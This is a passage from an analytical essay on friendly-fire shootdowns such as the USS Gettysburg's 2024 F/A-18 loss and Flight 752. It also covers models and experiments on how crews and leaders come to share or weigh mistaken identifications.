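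The cruiser's radar contributed to the confusion. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the crew reduced radar coverage so that the ship's helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The carrier's radar plane was also having radar trouble. The two jets may therefore have appeared on the cruiser's displays abruptly and at short range, as a missile might.

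Anyone who believed that the IFF worked and that every friendly aircraft was on deck would almost have to conclude that a new track giving no reply was hostile. Both beliefs were false, and the watch held them because nobody had told them otherwise. The Vincennes crew's false belief that the aircraft was descending, by contrast, may have come from misreading a figure.

The crew probably then made a reading error. The investigators found that "multiple data points" should have identified the jets as friendly. The public accounts don't list them, but they may well have included speed and altitude, which can be checked without a working IFF. An aircraft descending through 2,000 feet toward a carrier at 300 knots is slow for a cruise missile, and anti-ship missiles usually fly close to the water at the end of their flight. The second aircraft was even higher.

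### Warnings that did not stop the firing

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" among the causes. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up, and persisting, when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs or failing to voice concerns, and for relying too much on the ship's technology.

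A sailor who recognizes a friendly jet may stay silent out of fear of the captain, overwork, or doubt, but one who does not know that the IFF is broken has much less reason to object. The watch change left at least some of the operators unaware of the fault, so their silence can be explained without deference to rank. The investigators wrote that Hodges had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it, which suggests that the people around him had also lost track of the situation.

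Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a different account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, which he wrote in early 2025, months before the Navy published its findings. Unnamed informants told him that two operators in the Gettysburg's CIC had correctly identified the jet. By their account, one received a valid Mode 5 reply before the helicopter landing interrupted radar coverage. When the radar picked the jet up again, somebody labeled it a "vampire", the code word for an incoming missile. The other operator recognized the jet by its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, but the computer failed to pass the message on. Eyer also heard that a woman on the carrier had said over the air-defense circuit that the aircraft was friendly, but not forcefully or often enough for anyone to act on it.

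If this is right, the Gettysburg's crew had the correct answer at least twice and lost it both times. The button press is the more instructive failure, because an operator who presses a button may assume that the message has arrived, without hearing whether the captain has understood it. Closed-loop communication would have exposed the fault immediately, because the operator would have heard nobody repeat the report back.

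Eyer's informants are somewhat credible because the Navy later confirmed much of what they said about the equipment. They blamed a computer program that delayed Mode 5 replies, electronic-warfare reports and Link 16 position reports. The investigators listed faults in the cruiser's IFF and in those position reports, and a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected other ships. The findings quoted in the press don't show whether the two operators or the woman on the carrier did what Eyer describes. A "lack of forceful backup" could mean that people warned the captain too quietly or not at all.

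Eyer adds that Aegis automatically challenges a target before launch and will not fire if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. This safeguard depended on the same faulty link as the crew's own identification, so its allowing the launch was not independent evidence that the target was hostile.

The strike group's staff outside the cruiser could also have intervened, because the group worked under command by negation. But the announcement that Shukla quotes gives only a track number, with no position, speed or reason for the identification. To object, a listener on the carrier would have had to find the track and recognize it as one of the carrier's own jets before the missile arrived.

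Air Force Times reports that the strike group had its first sign of trouble at 2325Z, when its lawyer saw the friendly symbols. Like Montford on the Vincennes, the lawyer had no task in the engagement and may have had more attention to spare. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain still did not order the cruiser to hold fire, and TWZ reports that the Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Command by negation assumes that the senior officer can follow events as fast as the subordinate acts, and in this case the cruiser fired its second missile about 40 seconds after the first.

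### A cruiser that seldom sailed with its carrier

The investigators traced much of this to training. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, and had rejoined the group in the Red Sea three days before it. One strike group official complained that the ships had practiced together for two days, working through a list with no time to try a procedure, see it fail and try another.

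The strike group also divided air defense between two ships. Officers on the carrier controlled the fighters and best knew where they were, while the Gettysburg controlled the missiles. This required close coordination, but the cruiser's crew had only a couple of printed slides from the strike briefing. According to Shukla, the slides left out the plan for the defending fighters, the zones where fighters and missiles could both engage, and the ranges at which one would hand targets over to the other. Members of the carrier's air wing could not recall anyone from the air and missile defense staff at the rehearsal meeting.

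Fatigue may have made things worse. Task & Purpose reports that the investigators thought "physiological and psychological factors" might have reduced the watch's understanding of events. The wording is as cautious as Fogarty's on stress in 1988, and it does not link fatigue to any particular mistake.

The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and begun 15 training initiatives. Better software should reduce the number of missing replies, but it won't show a new watch which systems have been failing. A short briefing at the handover might have given the Gettysburg's new watch that information.

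### Flight 752 and an Indian helicopter

On 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, a Tor battery near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 and killed all 176 people on board. The Tor is a Russian-made short-range system whose small crew works inside one vehicle. Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board published its final report in March 2021.

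According to the board, the crew failed to realign the radar with north after moving the vehicle, so every bearing on the display was wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from Tehran's international airport looked like a target approaching the capital from the southwest. The operator reported the target over the communications network, but the message never reached the coordination center. The rules did not allow the operator to fire without a reply, but the operator fired anyway, and launched a second missile less than a minute later when the target kept flying.

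The bearing was wrong because of a human mistake during set-up. For the operator, this had the same effect as a machine error, because reading the display more carefully would not have corrected it. The crew could have discovered the mistake by checking the display against a known landmark or an earlier airliner from the same airport, since the aircraft would have appeared in an impossible place. The coordination center was the other safeguard, since the military took part in clearing civilian departures that morning. The operator should have held fire when the network was silent, but he evidently treated the silence as permission, or as a reason to stop waiting. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the force that operated the battery, said that the operator had taken the airliner for a cruise missile and had about ten seconds to decide.

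The Indian case is the least documented. On 27 February 2019, during an air battle with Pakistan over Kashmir, an Indian surface-to-air missile hit an Indian Mi-17 helicopter near Srinagar, killing six airmen and a civilian on the ground. In October 2019, the head of the Indian Air Force, Rakesh Kumar Singh Bhadauria, acknowledged that a court of inquiry had found that an Indian missile hit the helicopter, and he called the shootdown a big mistake. The air force has not published the inquiry.

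Indian press reports say that the helicopter's IFF was switched off and that the people controlling its flight and the people controlling the missiles coordinated poorly. They also indicate that senior officers at the air base, not just a missile operator, were involved in the decision. In 2023 a court-martial recommended dismissing the base's chief operations officer. Without access to the inquiry, nobody outside the air force can say with confidence who first called the helicopter hostile, what that person saw, or whether anyone objected.

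| | Gettysburg, 2024 | Flight 752, 2020 | Mi-17, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine error | IFF and data links lost friendly identifications | Misaligned radar gave false bearings | None made public; IFF reportedly off |
| Reading error | Crew missed signs that the jets were friendly | Operator took a climbing airliner for a missile | Someone took a helicopter for a threat |
| Failed communication | IFF fault not passed on; cease-fire calls had no effect | Report never reached the coordination center | Poor coordination between flight control and missile crew |
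| Role of rank | Captain decided; subordinates did not correct him | Operator fired without a superior's approval | Senior officers reportedly involved in the decision |

In all three cases, people elsewhere in the same force knew, or could easily have found out, what the aircraft was, but that information did not reach the people firing in time. The crews also seem to have treated the lack of a friendly identification as evidence that the aircraft was hostile, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado in 2003.

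The decision-makers' ranks show no such pattern. On the Gettysburg, a captain made the decision, while in Iran the operator acted without a senior officer's consent. A better example of plain obedience is an accident in which a ship fired missiles at another ship. The Naval Safety Center's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* explains that two operators did not know the identity of the ships they were tracking and engaging. They knew only that a lieutenant and another operator had told them to do it. Their headsets connected them only to that other operator, which discouraged questions, as did the hierarchy.

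### The crews nobody investigates

All these inquiries began after a missile had hit something. They are useful for tracing how an error passed through one crew, but they are weak evidence of which conditions make such errors more likely. To learn whether an unreported IFF fault raises the risk of a shootdown, researchers would have to compare ships with and without the fault and count the correct and incorrect engagements in each group. An accident report covers only a single ship that had the fault and fired on its own side.

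More than 30 American surface warships took part in sustained combat in the Red Sea campaign, and the Navy officer who briefed reporters said that the IFF problem was "across the board". Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times by the night of the shootdown, yet only the Gettysburg is known to have brought down an American jet. The IFF fault was therefore far from sufficient to cause a shootdown. It may still have multiplied a very small risk, but nobody can calculate by how much without figures for the other ships. The same is true of tired crews, rushed training and subordinates who did not speak up, all of which an investigator could probably find on ships that never fired at friendly forces.

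Luck also affects which mistakes get an inquiry. In February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea fired at an American MQ-9 drone, but its missiles missed because the ship's radar malfunctioned, according to a Business Insider article reposted by Ubiratã Online. That crew's decision to fire was as mistaken as the Gettysburg's, but no aircraft was lost. Central Command's first announcement about the Gettysburg mentioned only the jet the cruiser had hit, not the one it had narrowly missed.

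The United States has lost additional aircraft to friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) quotes Central Command as blaming another American aircraft for the latest loss, on 4 December, so that incident provides no evidence about crews in ships or missile batteries.

The investigators usually work for the state whose crew fired. Iran denied for three days that it had shot down flight 752. The Navy redacted the names of those responsible and any punishments from the Gettysburg report. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* reports that a senior Navy official told reporters the consequences could range from losing a watch qualification to proceedings under military law. Witnesses who face such penalties have a reason to remember being less certain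 than they were.

Outsiders can rarely check official reports. For *Review of USAF Investigation of Fratricide Incident*, GAO, Congress's audit agency, examined an earlier Air Force inquiry. It received thousands of classified documents, but the Department of Defense barred it from interviewing key officials, arguing that interviews would compromise the independence of military justice.

When a navy investigates itself, it sometimes faults its senior officers. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the Gettysburg investigation, wrote in it that he had failed to assess the strike group's accumulated risk. An admission like that is more believable than a finding that blames only a ship's captain, because it goes against the writer's own interests.

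Engagements that crews called off offer a partial check, and the Gettysburg may have had one that same night. The cruiser also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire. Because the same people with the same faulty equipment stopped short of the same mistake, knowing why would be more useful than another list of things that went wrong, but the published accounts don't give the reason. Someone may have recognized the jet, a cease-fire call may finally have got through, or the crew may have run out of time.

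More is known about two earlier crews that held fire, one on the frigate Sides in 1988 and the other, if Riggs's sources are right, in a Patriot battery in 2003. Each had either more time or less to fear than the nearby crew that fired, which suggests that having time helps prevent mistaken shootdowns at least as much as skill does. But these cases came to light only because the other crew had shot something down, so they are not a fair sample of restraint either. A fair sample would require a navy's or army's recordings of every engagement, including those in which nothing happened.

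## Theory and computer models of how a group settles on a wrong reading

Accident investigators start with a crew that fired and work backward, and they nearly always find that somebody did something wrong. A modeler instead starts by deciding how accurate each crew member is and who hears whom, then works out what the crew will come to believe. The modeler can then test whether competent, honest people can end up sharing a false belief just because of how they pass on reports.

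### Four reports from one observation

Suppose a captain thinks there is a 20% chance that an approaching aircraft is descending. A crew member who checks the altitude will report a descent 60% of the time if the aircraft is descending and 20% of the time if it isn't. A report of a descent is therefore three times as likely if the aircraft is descending as if it isn't.

Bayes's rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, is easiest to apply to odds. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and each independent report multiplies the odds by three. One report raises them to 0.75, a probability of about 43%. Four independent reports raise them to 0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 20.25, a probability of about 95%. But if three of the four crew members just repeat the first, they would say "descending" whatever the aircraft was doing, so their reports leave the odds unchanged and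 the probability stays at about 43%.

Real crews probably fall in between. Suppose each of the three later speakers repeats what he has heard half the time and checks for himself the other half. Each will then say "descending" 80% of the time if that is true and 60% of the time if it is false, so each report multiplies the odds that it is true by only 1.33.

| What the captain has heard | Chance that the aircraft is descending |
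|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| One report | 43% |
| Four reports, three of them repeats | 43% |
| Four reports, with each later speaker repeating half the time | 64% |
| Four independent reports | 95% |

Admiral Crowe doubted that the Vincennes watchstanders had independently come to believe the aircraft was descending, which is a reason to doubt how strong their agreement was as evidence.

Counting repeats as new evidence also makes a crew harder to correct. If a fifth person independently checks the altitude and reports no descent, the odds halve, assuming the same error rates. For a captain who has correctly counted the earlier reports as one observation, the probability drops from 43% to 27%. If the captain has mistakenly counted them as four, it drops only from 95% to 91%, and the captain will probably fire anyway.

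The 20% and the factor of three are invented, and nobody has measured either for a real crew. Whatever the true values, a pure repeat adds no information, however accurate the first observer was. People who check separately can still make the same mistake, because a machine error misleads everyone who reads the same display.

### When the first speakers decide for everyone

The repeaters in that example were careless. People who weigh every report sensibly can also lose information if they speak in turn and announce only their conclusions.

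Suppose a crew starts out thinking a climb and a descent equally likely, and each person's own reading is right three times out of four. The first two speakers both say "descending". If each relied on his own reading, the odds are now 9 to 1 in favor of a descent. The third person's reading shows a climb, which cuts those odds to 3 to 1. He sensibly still says "descending", and nobody else learns that his display showed a climb. The fourth person is in the same position, and so is everyone after that. Economists call this an information cascade.

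How much accuracy a crew loses by sharing conclusions instead of figures depends on its size. If five people read out their figures and the crew goes with the majority, it will be wrong about 10% of the time. If they announce conclusions in turn, and anyone who sees even odds goes with his own reading, the fifth speaker will be wrong about 12% of the time. With 11 people, the error rates are about 3% for pooled figures and 10% for conclusions. When people announce only conclusions, the larger crew gains little from its extra members because most of their readings never reach the others.

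The order of speaking matters for the same reason. If two of the 11 have misread the display, the other nine will easily outvote them when the group pools its figures, but everyone will follow the two if they speak first.

When a crew member says "F-14" over a voice net, listeners hear a conclusion that they can accept or reject, but they can't examine the evidence for it. A report such as "one Mode II reply, none on later queries" lets them judge the evidence themselves. Reporting the evidence takes longer, though, and the Vincennes's net was already overloaded.

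People in a cascade who reason well know that most of the reports they have heard are uninformative. Their confidence stays at about 90% before they look at their own displays, and strong independent evidence can still change their minds. If a crew in a cascade counts every report as new evidence, it will become nearly certain based on only two readings.

### Hutchins's simulated crews

Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist and cognitive scientist who had studied navigation teams on Navy ships, simulated groups whose members influence one another continuously instead of speaking in turn. He first presented the work in *The social organization of distributed cognition* (Hutchins, 1991) and later included it in the fifth chapter of *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995), which examines how communication patterns give a group cognitive properties of its own.

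Each simulated person is a small network of units. Each unit represents one hypothesis about the situation, and its activation is a number that represents how strongly the person accepts that hypothesis. Positive links join hypotheses that support each other, and negative links join those that conflict. In a CIC, "fighter" would have a positive link to "attacking" and a negative link to "scheduled flight." Some units also receive evidence from outside. The computer repeatedly adjusts the activations until the network settles into a pattern that fits the links and the evidence as well as possible, which is why modelers call it a constraint-satisfaction network.

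Even a single network shows confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against an interpretation one has already formed. Once most of the units for "attacking fighter" are active, they suppress the units that contradict that interpretation, and any new contrary evidence has to overcome all the active units.

Hutchins then connected the networks by linking units in one person's network to the same units in another's, so that one person's acceptance of a hypothesis pushed the other toward accepting it. He could vary who communicated with whom, about which hypotheses, when, and how persuasively, with persuasiveness set by the strength of the links between people. He could also vary the links among each person's hypotheses, the evidence each person received and the activations each started with.

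As he raised the persuasiveness, the networks moved faster and in groups toward one of the available interpretations, and once there they "respond only a little to additional evidence from the environment" (passages reprinted in *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence*, Hutchins, 2020). *Exploring the Dynamics of Collective Cognition Using a Computational Model* (Smart, Sycara and Richardson) reports that groups that communicated from the outset usually showed more extreme confirmation bias than isolated individuals did.

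This happens because the networks feed back into one another. If one person leans slightly toward "fighter", the lean passes to a colleague, whose own "fighter" unit becomes more active and in turn strengthens the first person's. Neither network can distinguish input that originated in its own activity from other input. In a crew of six where everyone communicates with everyone, each person receives input from five colleagues and only one stream of outside evidence. If communication starts before people have absorbed their own evidence, their colleagues' early guesses can outweigh it.

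Crew members who each settle on a reading before they communicate are more likely to disagree, especially if they had different evidence or expectations, so some may be right when others are wrong. But the captain still has to choose between their readings, and the longer they wait to share them, the later the captain learns of a disagreement.

Hutchins compared his results with an experiment in which Robert Buckhout asked groups of witnesses to jointly describe a crime suspect. The joint descriptions were more complete than the individual ones but had significantly more false details, many of them stereotyped. The witnesses, like the simulated networks, seem to have filled gaps with details that fit. But the experiment tested memory after the event, so it resembles the Vincennes crew's testimony more than their reports during the approach.

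### How four agents shared one expectation

A later paper by Smart, Sycara and Klapiscak, *A Constraint Satisfaction Model of Collective Sensemaking*, describes simulated people, or agents, that must decide whether an unseen animal is a cat or a bird. Each agent has six beliefs. "Cat" supports "has fur" and "meows", "bird" supports "has feathers" and "tweets", and the cat beliefs conflict with the bird beliefs. The animals could stand for any two rival identifications, such as an airliner and a fighter.

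At each step, the computer adds up the pushes on a belief. If the total is positive, the belief's activation moves toward its maximum according to this rule:

new activation = old activation + total push × (maximum − old activation)

With a maximum of 1, an activation of 0.3 and a total push of 0.2, the new activation is 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.44. If a colleague's report raises the total push to 0.4, the new activation is 0.58. The rule treats a colleague's report the same as the agent's own reasoning and has no way to discount a repeat.

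Smart's group ran the model with four agents, all connected to one another. Two had weak evidence of a cat, one had mostly cat evidence with some sign of feathers, and one had evidence only of feathers. The starting activations for this evidence added up to 1.7 for a cat and 0.7 for a bird. Every agent also started with an expectation of 0.5 that the animal was a bird.

When the agents did not communicate, the two with only cat evidence settled on "cat", the third remained undecided, and the fourth settled on "bird". When they communicated at every fourth step, the first two still chose "cat" but were less confident. When they communicated at every step, all four quickly settled on "bird". Communicating during only the first five steps also led them to "bird", while communicating late in the run left them about where they would have been alone.

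The expectation probably caused much of the error. Counting it once brings the case for a bird to 1.2, still less than the 1.7 for a cat, but counting it once for each agent brings the total for a bird to 2.7. The model doesn't simply add these numbers, but the comparison shows how constant communication could make one shared assumption look like four separate votes. Similarly, everyone in a crew may expect a fighter, but only because they all heard the same intelligence briefing.

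The modelers also compared agents that exchanged only beliefs about features, such as fur, with agents that exchanged only conclusions. With constant communication, both groups wrongly settled on "bird", and the modelers concluded that the type of report made little difference. But the three agents that had some cat evidence ended up more confident in "bird" when they exchanged conclusions, with activations of 0.82 to 0.94, compared with 0.43 to 0.52 when they exchanged features.

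An agent that expects a bird becomes more ready to believe that it has feathers, then passes on that belief as if it had observed them. An operator who reads "12,000 feet" correctly gives the same number whatever he expects, so the comparison is weaker evidence about him than about an operator whose expectation has already affected what he sees. Fogarty's medical advisers suspected that this had happened on the Vincennes.

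### Why one correction may not be enough

When several beliefs support one another, correcting only one can make a person's picture of the situation less coherent. *Collective Cognition*, by Smart, Huynh and colleagues, shows this with three yes-or-no beliefs about military planning, and the same structure fits beliefs about an approaching aircraft. Suppose an officer believes that the aircraft is a fighter, that it is not on a scheduled flight and that it is attacking. "Fighter" and "attacking" support each other, and both conflict with "scheduled flight", so correcting only the belief about the flight would make the officer's picture less coherent.

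The officer's three beliefs are consistent with one another. If the officer changes any one of them, it conflicts with the other two. The opposite reading, in which a scheduled airliner is not attacking, is just as consistent, but the officer has to change all three beliefs to reach it. Someone who is uncomfortable with contradictions will tend to reject corrections that arrive one at a time, even if all of them are true.

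This may help explain why Montford's "possible COMAIR" had so little effect on the Vincennes. He questioned the type of aircraft but left the officers to work out what that meant for everything else they believed. "Possible airliner, climbing, inside the airway, civilian code only" would have given them a complete alternative, but it would have taken longer to say, and nobody has tested whether this crew would have listened to it.

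### Belief cascades in hierarchical teams

Hutchins's simulated groups are small, and the simplest models connect every member to every other. Glinton and colleagues (2010), whose work Smart, Huynh and colleagues review, simulated much larger teams in which only some members have sensors and the others rely on what their neighbors tell them. The sensors are sometimes wrong. Each member estimates the probability that some fact is true and communicates only when that probability crosses a threshold.

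The size of the resulting cascades depends on how much credibility agents give their neighbors. Beliefs do not spread if agents give them very little, and large cascades are common if they give them so much that a single neighbor can persuade an agent. In between, most changes stay local, but occasionally one spreads through the entire team. In one example of this middle case, nine sensor readings convince only one of ten agents and leave others at 79%, just below the 80% threshold. A tenth reading then convinces everyone.

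A listener in such a team would hear very little and then a burst of agreement. The burst might reflect one new reading and a lot of earlier doubt that nobody had voiced. The agreement could still be correct, because the earlier readings were evidence too, but its size and suddenness are little help in judging whether it is. Crews could reveal this buildup of doubt by reporting uncertain judgments earlier, but that would add traffic on the net.

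Glinton's team compared several patterns of connection. More trust produced larger cascades in all of them, but the effect was weaker in hierarchical networks. Hierarchy in the model is a pattern of who hears whom, so a warship's clear chain of command does not necessarily weaken the effect. On the Vincennes, so many stations had joined net 15/16, the main voice circuit, that a petty officer's report could reach the captain and most of the others at once. Despite the ship's hierarchy of rank, this circuit was closer to a network in which everyone hears everyone.

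Paruchuri and colleagues (2010) extended the model by adding agents that represented humans to a group of software agents. The "human" agents changed their beliefs less often, and the other agents gave them more weight. Adding a few helped beliefs spread, but adding many slowed the spread. A senior officer who seldom speaks but carries great weight resembles one of these agents, though the agents in the model cannot give orders or punish anyone. Experiments with people would be needed to show whether real crews weigh reports by rank.

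### How far the simulations can be trusted

Simulations let researchers rerun a situation many times, changing one thing, such as when people start talking. Smart and colleagues point out that this would be difficult or impossible with real organizations, and that experiments with people often use small groups and tasks that may not resemble real work. A simulation can prove that a mechanism is sufficient to produce an effect. Hutchins's networks show that a group can be more biased than its members without anyone lying, panicking or deferring to rank. The networks can't show how often this happens in a CIC, or that it happened on 3 July 1988.

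The results also depend on the parameter values. Models of scientific communities by Kevin Zollman and Erich Kummerfeld had shown that groups sometimes learn better when members are less connected. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) found that this result does not hold up when the parameter values change. In the cat-and-bird runs, the links between agents were as strong as the links among an agent's own beliefs. A crew whose members trust their own displays more than they trust their colleagues might not converge so easily, but the published runs did not test this.

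In the models in *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, moderate confirmation bias often improves group learning, while stronger bias can hurt it. One possible explanation, from Smart (2017) in *Mandevillian intelligence*, is that people who stubbornly defend different answers examine each one more thoroughly than impartial people would, and the group can then compare the answers. This requires a group that starts with different views and has time to debate them. A crew that hears "F-14" over a shared net within seconds may have neither.

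In *Naval Collective Intelligence*, a 1998 review of Hutchins's book, the statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote that the models "really do nothing for the argument" and suspected they were a "hazing ritual" of Hutchins's department. He has a point, since networks built to copy one another will obviously tend to agree. It is less obvious that they will agree on something most of their evidence contradicts, or that the same agents will do better if they communicate later. Experimenters can test both of these results.

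The models explain how a false belief takes hold in a crew that doesn't check it. Their most serious omission for air defense is that the simulated people can't look again, which is the action most likely to correct such a belief. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that real people seek out information, while their agents only process what they receive. Golf Whiskey could have glanced at the character read-out, and the Patriot crews could perhaps have checked the speed of the supposed missile.

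### Shared knowledge and shared activity

Psychologists have proposed two main theories of what makes a team think well together, and they lead to different advice for crews. Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse developed one of them, the theory of shared mental models, in the early 1990s to explain how expert teams coordinate under time pressure with little discussion. They proposed that the members' overlapping knowledge lets them anticipate one another's needs.

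Nancy Cooke and colleagues later proposed interactive team cognition, which treats a team's thinking as something its members do together rather than as knowledge they hold. On this view, two crews with the same knowledge can perform very differently because only one of them passes on information promptly and adapts when something breaks.

The theories require different measurements. Researchers studying shared mental models typically test each member's understanding and compare the answers, while those studying interactive team cognition record who told whom what, and when, during the task. A written test might show that a Patriot battalion's tactical director does not know what "ready" does to a launcher in automatic mode, but it would be less likely to show that an identification supervisor addresses a crucial report to "all stations".

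In his review, Shalizi saw nothing in Hutchins's account of navigation that required the team to have a representation of its own, beyond those of its members. This objection also applies to strong versions of the interactive theory. The same is true of a CIC, where every altitude is on some display or in somebody's head. Researchers who accept this could still find that a crew's pattern of communication predicts its mistakes better than its members' test scores do. That is an empirical question, and the theories are compatible enough for both kinds of measurement to matter.

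A shared understanding helps a crew coordinate faster, but it can also spread one mistake through the whole crew. In Hutchins's simulations, people are likely to reach different interpretations if they differ in background knowledge, evidence or expectations. Training everyone to understand situations in the same way removes some of those differences. The crew will then agree sooner, but its agreement will be weaker evidence that it is right.

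Shared understanding is most dangerous when it includes what the aircraft probably is. Knowledge of the equipment and one another's jobs is safer to share, and crew members need it to notice when a colleague's report doesn't make sense. An operator who doesn't know that the IFF range gate stays where someone left it has no reason to ask whether a Mode II reply came from the airfield. A crew could therefore train together on equipment and roles but have a second person read an aircraft's altitude and IFF replies before hearing what the first person thinks it is.

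## Experiments on rank, stress and whose report counts

The simulated crews in Hutchins's models had no captain, but on a warship one person decides and the others advise. A false belief can therefore persist because a junior who doubts a report keeps quiet, or because a senior accepts a confident report without checking it. Teaching juniors to speak up helps with the first fault but not the second, and may even give seniors more confident reports to accept. Psychologists have studied both faults in laboratories, where they can give dozens of teams the same problem.

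### A leader with three advisers

In *Multilevel Theory of Team Decision-Making*, Hollenbeck et al. (1995) proposed a theory of teams in which members with different expertise advise a leader who makes the decision. They tested it in two studies with 492 college students working on a computerized command-and-control simulator. Hedlund's (1997) dissertation from the same research group at Michigan State University, *The Influence of Sex Composition and Task Sex-Linkage on Decision Making*, describes the task in detail.

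Four people sit at networked computers. One plays the commander of an aircraft carrier and leads the team, and the others play a coastal air-defense post, a radar plane and a cruiser. Aircraft appear one at a time, and the team chooses one of seven responses to each, from 1 (ignore it) to 7 (defend against it). Nine facts describe each aircraft, and three rules determine how to combine them. For example, one rule is that an aircraft is highly threatening if it is fast, descending sharply and flying straight at the carrier.

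Each adviser knows two of the three rules and so needs six facts. Advisers can look up only some of these facts and have to get the rest from colleagues. Each adviser then sends the leader a recommended response. The leader knows none of the rules, so has to rely on the advisers. After each decision, the team learns how accurate the decision was.

The theory uses three measures to explain why some teams are more accurate than others. *Team informity* is the share of needed facts that the advisers obtained. If each adviser needs six facts and gets three, team informity is 50%.

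*Staff validity* is how well the advisers' recommendations predict the correct response. To measure it, the researchers correlate each adviser's recommendations with the correct responses across all the aircraft, then average the three correlations.

*Hierarchical sensitivity* is how well the leader weights the advisers' recommendations. The researchers measure it with two regressions, which estimate how much each recommendation contributes to a result when the others are held constant. The first gives the weights that would best predict the correct response, and the second gives the weights the leader used. The score is the average difference between the two sets, so a lower score means better sensitivity.

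Suppose the radar plane's operator has given the most accurate advice and the cruiser's operator the least accurate, but the leader finds the cruiser's operator more convincing.

| Adviser | Recommended response | Weight the adviser deserves | Weight the leader gives | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar plane | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Coastal air defense | 5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cruiser | 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

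With the deserved weights, the weighted average of the recommendations is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 6 = 3.3. With the leader's weights it is 5.0, almost two steps more aggressive, although the best adviser thought the aircraft was close to harmless. The leader's sensitivity score is the average absolute difference between the leader's three weights and the deserved ones, 0.33.

### How much the three measures explain

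According to Hedlund, earlier tests of the theory explained between 27% and 43% of the variance in accuracy, meaning the differences in accuracy from team to team. Hedlund's own study had 87 teams. In 43 of them the students judged aircraft, and in the other 44 they judged sick newborns in a nursing version of the task with the same structure. The three measures explained 47% of the variance, and 52% once Hedlund allowed for combinations of them. Teams were most accurate when they were both well informed and well led, in the sense that the leader weighted the advisers properly. (The study's main question was whether the mix of men and women mattered, and it made no significant difference to accuracy.)

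Informity and staff validity each accounted for just over 20 percentage points, and hierarchical sensitivity for only four. But the three measures overlap, and Hedlund entered sensitivity last, so its four points include only what the other two had left unexplained. The small figure therefore doesn't show that the leader's weighting hardly matters.

Hollenbeck, Ilgen and colleagues later tested the theory on the naval task with 380 people in 95 teams, in *Extending the multilevel theory of team decision making* (1998). The theory's measures again explained over half of the variance.

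These percentages are high for research on teams, but they partly reflect how the theory's variables are defined, since a team's decisions can hardly be far off if the advisers' recommendations closely follow the correct response and the leader weights them properly. The theory is more useful for locating a failure than for predicting one. It distinguishes cases where a fact never reached the person who could interpret it, cases where that person misinterpreted it, and cases where the leader listened to the wrong person. Kang (2015), in *A proposed improvement to the multilevel theory for hierarchical decision-making teams*, criticized the original measures and proposed keeping only two, one for the members' accuracy and one for the leader's weighting.

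*Accuracy Decomposition and Team Decision-Making* (1998) reports a more serious limit. Across 105 teams, the theory held whether the advisers were more or less specialized, but not for every component of accuracy. A team can be inaccurate because it can't tell dangerous aircraft from harmless ones, or because it can but always errs in the same direction. An adviser who rates every aircraft exactly one step too dangerous still has a perfect correlation with the correct responses. Staff validity therefore doesn't detect a constant bias toward "hostile", which may be the most dangerous error for a crew deciding whether to fire. Hierarchical sensitivity doesn't detect it either, because it compares only weights.

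Staff validity also doesn't measure whether advisers form their judgments independently. If two advisers copy a third who is usually right, the average correlation stays high, though the leader receives only one independent judgment.

A leader with perfect sensitivity could still have made Golf Whiskey's mistake on the Vincennes. The weight an adviser deserves depends on his accuracy over many aircraft, so Golf Whiskey was probably right on average to give a lot of weight to operators he had found reliable. But he needed to notice the one occasion when a reliable operator was wrong, and he could not have done that by applying fixed weights.

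### Leaders who went on trusting a poor adviser

In 1986, two Swedish psychologists, Berndt Brehmer and Roger Hagafors, studied leaders who received judgments from several experts. Smith (1998), a U.S. Army major, describes their experiments in the monograph *Incorporating Feedback into the Military Decision Making Process*. In some cases, the experts were equally good and had equally informative evidence. In others, one expert had worse evidence or was less able than the rest.

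The leaders correctly gave equal weight to equal experts. When one expert was worse, they noticed and relied on that expert a little less, but not nearly enough. They also showed no sign of examining the evidence themselves. Crist found a similar fault in Golf Whiskey, but Smith mentions no gunfire or serious time pressure here.

In the 1998 study by Hollenbeck and colleagues, experience improved the advisers' recommendations but did not by itself improve how leaders weighted them. Leaders weighted the recommendations better when teams received process feedback, which told them how they were doing on the three measures and not just whether the last decision had been right. Process feedback also led members to help a colleague who was short of facts. It worked for both experienced and inexperienced teams.

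Real crews get much less feedback than either group. After an aircraft flies past a warship, its identity often stops mattering, and nobody compares it with what each operator said. A captain can serve with the same people for years and have only a vague idea of how often each of them is wrong. However, the students practiced for only a few sessions in a laboratory, and a captain may learn things from years at sea with the same crew that can't be learned in that time.

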